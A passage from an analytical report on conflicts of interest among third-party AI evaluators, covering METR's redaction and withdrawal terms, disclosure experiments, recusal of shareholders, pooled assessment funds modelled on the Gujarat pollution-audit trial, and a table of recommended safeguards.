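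But METR also let any company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company had approved the use of its confidential information. A company could have read a damning private report and withdrawn without the public ever knowing that it took part. Nothing suggests that any company did this, but readers can't rule it out, and any withdrawals would probably have made the industry look safer than it was.

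The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR flagged a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a specific note. The report's opening assurance about redactions therefore covers less than it may appear to.

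METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the process, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is often good practice, but METR's account doesn't show whether it would have been equally quick to drop a weak claim that flattered a company. The lack of comparisons is a clearer loss, because a customer choosing between two developers, or a regulator deciding which to inspect first, would have liked to know which one monitored its agents better.

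METR stands by its conclusions and says that future assessments need clearer rules on what companies must disclose. The companies didn't need to give METR gifts to obtain these concessions, because they were free to refuse.

A reader who commented on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring of 2026. By the autumn, developers had publicly promised to give evaluators access, and a developer that stopped working with a well-known evaluator would have had to explain why. This gives METR more bargaining power, though that power could fade if the public loses interest.

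#### Friends, colleagues and future employers

Some METR staff have strong social ties to developers' employees, and METR shares a research centre called Constellation with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement about this and argues that METR couldn't meet the standard for accountants, who generally shouldn't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR's statement isn't detailed enough to show how many of its staff would fail such a test. A company's auditors can usually find colleagues in another office who have never met the client. AI evaluators work in a field of a few hundred people, many of whom live near San Francisco, so it is harder to find evaluators who don't know a developer's staff.

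People also move between developers and evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and METR hired a senior economist from OpenAI in 2025. These moves bring evaluators knowledge they badly need. Moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying. METR's refusal of company money doesn't prevent an employee from hoping for a job at a developer, and neither do any of Apollo's four published clauses.

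Evaluators also depend on developers' employees for information. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, and that two of them said publicly they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, an evaluator with excellent rules on gifts could still hear very little from the people who know where the problems are.

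### Is a partial limit better than none?

Apollo Research wants AI evaluation to follow the model of larger, well-established industries, in most of which the assessor charges a fee but refuses certain other benefits. This approach would still leave some pressure on evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also recommend limits on auditors' finances, but acknowledge that fees and access will still influence auditors.

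This position makes sense if pressures add up. In the earlier example of a renewable grant, refusing the grant removed $180,000 of the $195,000 at stake, and the remaining $15,000 is no reason to accept the grant. Evaluators can also easily avoid taking a developer's grant, whereas nobody has found a way to inspect an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

Gyges and Bak-Coleman worry more about how the public will interpret such limits. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. He thinks presenting this arrangement as real oversight is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid oversight altogether.

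Partial limits can make reports more reliable and still leave readers worse informed. Suppose a ban on gifts raises the share of favourable reports that are correct from 80% to 85%, but readers who hear about the ban start to think 95% are correct. Those readers would then overestimate the reports' accuracy by ten percentage points. A developer would have good reason to encourage this by advertising that its evaluator "takes no money from AI companies" without mentioning who can end the evaluator's access.

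Gyges's argument is a good reason not to oversell the limits, but it doesn't justify dropping them. An evaluator that took gifts would be just as dependent on access and would have another reason to be lenient. Much of his best evidence also comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR can hardly have hidden these weaknesses. His complaint about METR's lack of authority is separate from the problem of bias, since even an impartial METR couldn't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

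The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, pays little attention to either worry. It wants assessors with independent judgement, but its main requirements for a good assessment are rigorous methods, expertise, suitable access and security. It sets no limits on gifts or investments. It says a developer's own staff can carry out some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams doing the original work. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

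The Forum sees outside assessment as a supplement to developers' internal work, which developers arrange when they think it useful. It says developers should give assessors only the minimum information necessary, because a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. It also warns that few organisations can do this work well, and that the field won't grow enough without sustainable funding.

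Developers have an obvious interest in keeping control of access, but they are right about the shortage of evaluators and money, and their concern about leaks is reasonable. None of this requires evaluators to accept developers' gifts or investments. A developer that wants the field to grow can pay a fair price for evaluations or contribute to a fund that somebody else controls.

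## Can disclosure, recusal or pooled money replace a ban?

Refusing developers' money is hard on small evaluators, and three milder safeguards might work instead. An evaluator could accept a side arrangement and disclose it, or keep the affected employee away from the evaluation. A third party could also collect the developer's money and decide who receives it.

### Do advisers behave better after disclosing a conflict?

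Disclosure takes little effort, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. But it leaves the conflict in place and depends on readers to estimate how much the conflict has biased the advice and correct for it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that readers correct too little for a disclosed conflict of interest and that disclosure can make the advice itself worse. In their experiment with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, some students guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins after a ten-second look from about a metre away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Others were advisers, who examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read. One group of advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The other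 two groups earned more when it was too high, and in one of these the guesser saw a note in large type explaining how the adviser was paid.

A second experiment by the same researchers used 261 people and more realistic material. According to Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, advisers suggested sale prices for four houses near the campus, using tax valuations and recent sales that the guessers couldn't see. Each guesser kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied out the disclosure by hand.

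| | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: average error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: average advice (true average about $190,400) | about $204,500 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: average guess | about $203,000 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
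| Houses: guesser's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, advisers with a conflict exaggerated more when they disclosed it. People guessing house prices took about $25,600 off the advice when they knew about the conflict and $11,200 when they didn't. But this extra $14,400 discount didn't offset the extra $19,300 that the advisers had added. Guessers who knew about the conflict earned over a third less than those who didn't.

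The average house guess was about $8,400 higher with disclosure, but chance could explain the difference. In the coin experiment, people tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion sometimes brought their guesses closer to the true value. The house experiment largely avoided this problem.

#### Why the advice got worse

Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect the reader to discount their advice. They may also feel that exaggeration is fair once they have warned the reader, which he calls moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

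The house advisers seem to have known they were exaggerating. The private estimates they gave the researchers, with a bonus for accuracy, averaged between $203,000 and $204,000 in both conflicted groups. Disclosure therefore changed what they wrote much more than what they believed. Few AI evaluators would knowingly publish a figure so far from their own opinion, so the experiment probably overstates how much disclosure would distort their reports. Moral licensing could still affect an honest evaluator, who may feel less need to question a conclusion that favors the developer after declaring its gift of free tokens.

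#### Results that qualify the experiments

Later experiments disagree about disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection fits AI evaluation well. A conflicted evaluator is more likely to give a developer the benefit of the doubt than to lie, and readers would struggle to know how much to correct for that.

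Reputation might also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition helps when the client is the person who relies on the advice. But AI developers usually choose their evaluators, while customers and regulators rely on the reports, so competition could make evaluators more lenient.

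Cain expects disclosure to help experienced readers, such as institutional investors and government officials, who have learned how much to discount, and he warns against concluding that it generally backfires. A regulator that reads dozens of evaluation reports might learn this too, though it would rarely find out which reports had been too lenient. A hospital choosing its first AI model would have no such experience.

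Disclosure also lets readers commission another test or ask the evaluator to change its policy, and Epoch AI did change its policy after the complaints about FrontierMath. The experiments couldn't measure this benefit because the guessers had no way to get a second opinion. Disclosure is therefore worth requiring even if it does little to make the original judgement fairer. But it shouldn't be the only protection against a large, continuing tie, particularly since telling clients about gifts made little difference in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment.

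### What a useful disclosure would contain

A bare warning is unlikely to help. Cain describes another experiment, in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States. Before answering, they saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the person suggesting it wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read only that the person might be trying to influence them. The suggested figures strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

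An evaluation report should therefore give readers enough detail to judge who had a reason to please the developer and what that person could affect. A disclosure with invented figures might contain the following:

- **Value.** The developer supplied tokens worth $300,000 at normal prices. The evaluator used $220,000 of them for this evaluation and $80,000 for other research, which was 0.8% of its yearly spending of $10 million.
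- **People.** Two of the nine staff on the project own shares in the developer. They ran automated tests and had no part in drafting the conclusions.
- **Recusals.** Another employee stepped aside in March because of her shares, after helping to design two of the tests.
- **Future ties.** The evaluator was not discussing grants, jobs or other business with the developer when it finished the report.
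- **Everything else.** The evaluator knows of no other ties.

The last item matters because when an evaluator mentions no shareholdings, readers can't tell whether it checked for them. AEF-1 already requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, but an evaluator could meet that general requirement with much less detail.

Some details about shareholdings are too personal to publish. ISED suggests giving different amounts of information to the public, trusted bodies and developers, mainly to keep dangerous test material from people who might misuse it. Evaluators could disclose shareholdings in a similar way, publishing each person's role on the project and giving names and amounts only to a regulator or standards body.

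A minimum amount for disclosure would save paperwork but could invite evasion. Cain argues that people may go to some expense to avoid the exact conditions that require disclosure. If the minimum were $30,000, a developer could make two payments of $20,000. Applying the minimum to the total paid over a year would prevent this. An evaluator might also avoid disclosure by turning down a gift, which would be a good result.

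Readers cannot tell from any of this how much to discount a conclusion. An evaluator can make that matter less by having someone with no ties to the developer review the judgements that were hardest to call. It can also publish its test plan before seeing any results, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a protection against bias.

### Recusing people who own shares

Recusal suits cases where only one person has a tie to a developer and somebody else can do the work. An engineer who owns $500,000 of a developer's shares can't soften a report she has no part in. The case for recusal rests more on this reasoning than on experiments.

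A staff member with a conflict of interest can still influence an assessment if her recusal is incomplete. She might choose the tests before stepping aside, comment on a draft, or decide next year's pay for the colleague who replaces her. The evaluator should therefore recuse her before anyone plans the tests, and keep her away from both the testing and the drafts.

When too many of the qualified people own shares in the developer, an evaluator could use the graded rule from Brundage and colleagues. It bars only the lead auditor from owning the shares directly and lets others keep theirs if they disclose them. The strictest limit then applies to the person with the most discretion, since the lead is responsible for the scope, conclusions and final report. Brundage and colleagues also suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and want evaluators to justify any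 departure from best practice.

#### Could the lead be a front?

Suppose the only person who understands a developer's monitoring system is a subcontractor who left the developer last year and still owns shares in the company. A lead evaluator who owns no shares could sign the report while the subcontractor made all the important decisions.

Brundage and colleagues reply that this objection isn't decisive because a lead could act as a front under any rules. The signatures they recommend have improved results in financial auditing. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a rule that stops shareholders from leading gives an evaluator a new reason to appoint a front. A signature also makes the lead responsible without giving her the knowledge she needs to disagree.

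Evaluators could make it easier to detect a lead who is only a front by recording who chose each test, who drafted each finding and where the lead overruled a specialist. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to document their evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to repeat the work. A reviewer should ask why if the record shows that the lead never changed anything.

#### When the whole organisation has the tie

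Recusing individuals can't remove the conflict of interest created when a developer invests in an evaluator. If a developer puts $4 million into an evaluator with 20 employees, the money helps to pay all of them. The evaluator could recuse the two people who negotiated the deal, but the other 18 would still work for an organisation that might need the developer's money again. The director who approves the final report would have the strongest reason to keep the developer happy.

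Evident's separation of researchers from commercial staff offers some protection, because the researchers may know little about individual deals. But the same chief executive is responsible for both groups, so complete recusal would require the whole organisation to decline the evaluation, which has the same effect as a ban. The same applies to large grants and joint ventures.

### Putting a third party in charge of the money

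Koivula and Tlaie want each developer to pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund. In July 2025 they estimated that a leading company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower figure is more than METR spent in 2024. At 0.05%, a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

The fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could bring its founding members together and provide the initial funding.

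Such a fund would remove much of the pressure from fees, but not the pressure from side arrangements. In the earlier example of a renewable grant, if the fund assigned future work without consulting the developer, the evaluator would no longer have $15,000 in fees at stake, but would still have $180,000 at stake in the grant.

If a pooled fund handles only fees, the grants that evaluators accept from developers still need a limit. But if developers' grants also went into the fund, and the fund alone decided who received them, no developer could punish an evaluator by withdrawing a grant. The fund could also pay for computing that evaluators now receive free from developers.

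Developers would keep some power over a pooled fund. If contributions were voluntary, they could all pay less after a report that embarrassed the industry. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but would need a law. The fund also couldn't give an evaluator access to an unreleased model unless the developer had agreed to accept any evaluator the fund chose.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in risky settings. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an evaluator underestimates a risk they have insured. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurers but point out that AI could cause global losses, which are harder to insure against than car crashes. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

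### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence for putting a third party between an assessor and its client comes from a study of factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent their reports to the regulator.

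The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than a proper set of measurements usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

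The trial covered 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
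- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

#### False reports fell by about 80%

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke. They reported that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the independent engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit.

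Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, whereas the engineers found only 14% there.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest firms.

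The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average fall depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap those readings, though they give good reasons to think the readings were real.

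#### Which part of the system worked?

The trial can't separate the effects of the four parts because the researchers introduced them together. Auditors began reporting noticeably higher pollution when accuracy pay started, which suggests that the pay helped. But every auditor under the new system got accuracy pay at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If auditors had received higher pay from the pool without checks on their work, plants could easily have undermined the pool with side payments. If engineers had checked the readings but plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business.

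The trial concerned fees, and the researchers didn't test gifts, grants or investments, so it supports an AI assessment fund much more than it supports replacing a ban on side arrangements. The researchers also warned about side payments, which is a reason to keep such a ban alongside a fund.

### Could AI evaluation copy Gujarat?

An AI fund could copy Gujarat's method of paying and randomly assigning auditors quite easily if there were enough evaluators. In the first year, 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat, all certified for the same job. An AI fund looking for a team to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents might find only two or three that were qualified, and choosing between them at random would do little to protect the developer from a poor one.

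Back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of the work, are harder. The team can rerun an automated test, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is adequate. The developer would also have to give the second team access. A fund could require this in its agreements and check only part of each selected evaluation. If it paid $400,000 for each of ten evaluations and $100,000 for each of two partial checks, the checks would add $200,000, or 5%, to the total cost.

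Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants severely. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once. Because of these penalties, more honest reports gave plants a reason to clean up. An AI developer that faces no penalty for an unfavorable report might ignore it, although a more honest report would still be more useful to everyone else.

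### The lightest safeguard for each arrangement

The table shows the lightest safeguard that seems adequate for each tie. Nobody has tested these safeguards on AI evaluators, so even the entries marked "evidence" rely on studies from other settings.

| Arrangement | Lightest adequate safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for the evaluation | An independent fund assigns and pays the evaluator, and has some of the work repeated | Evidence: the trial by Duflo and colleagues |
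| Personal gifts and hospitality | Refusal of anything more than trivial | Evidence that disclosure isn't enough, from the gift experiment; judgement on exempting trivial items |
| Lead evaluator's direct shares | Sale of the shares, or a different lead | Judgement |
| Other staff's direct shares | Disclosure, a narrow task and no say in the conclusions | Judgement |
| Shares held through a broad fund | None | Judgement, because the sums are usually small |
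| Developer's investment in the evaluator | Refusal of the investment or of the evaluation | Judgement |
| Renewable grants | Refusal, unless an independent fund chooses who receives them | Judgement, with indirect support from the Gujarat trial |
| Sponsorship | Disclosure in advance if small; otherwise the same as for grants | Judgement |
| Free tokens for the evaluation | Disclosure of their value and of how many attempts each model had | Judgement |
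| Free tokens for other research | Disclosure of their yearly value if small; otherwise payment by a donor or fund | Judgement |
| Consulting, data sales and joint ventures | Refusal of the business or of the evaluation | Judgement |
| Later jobs at the developer | A cooling-off period | Judgement |
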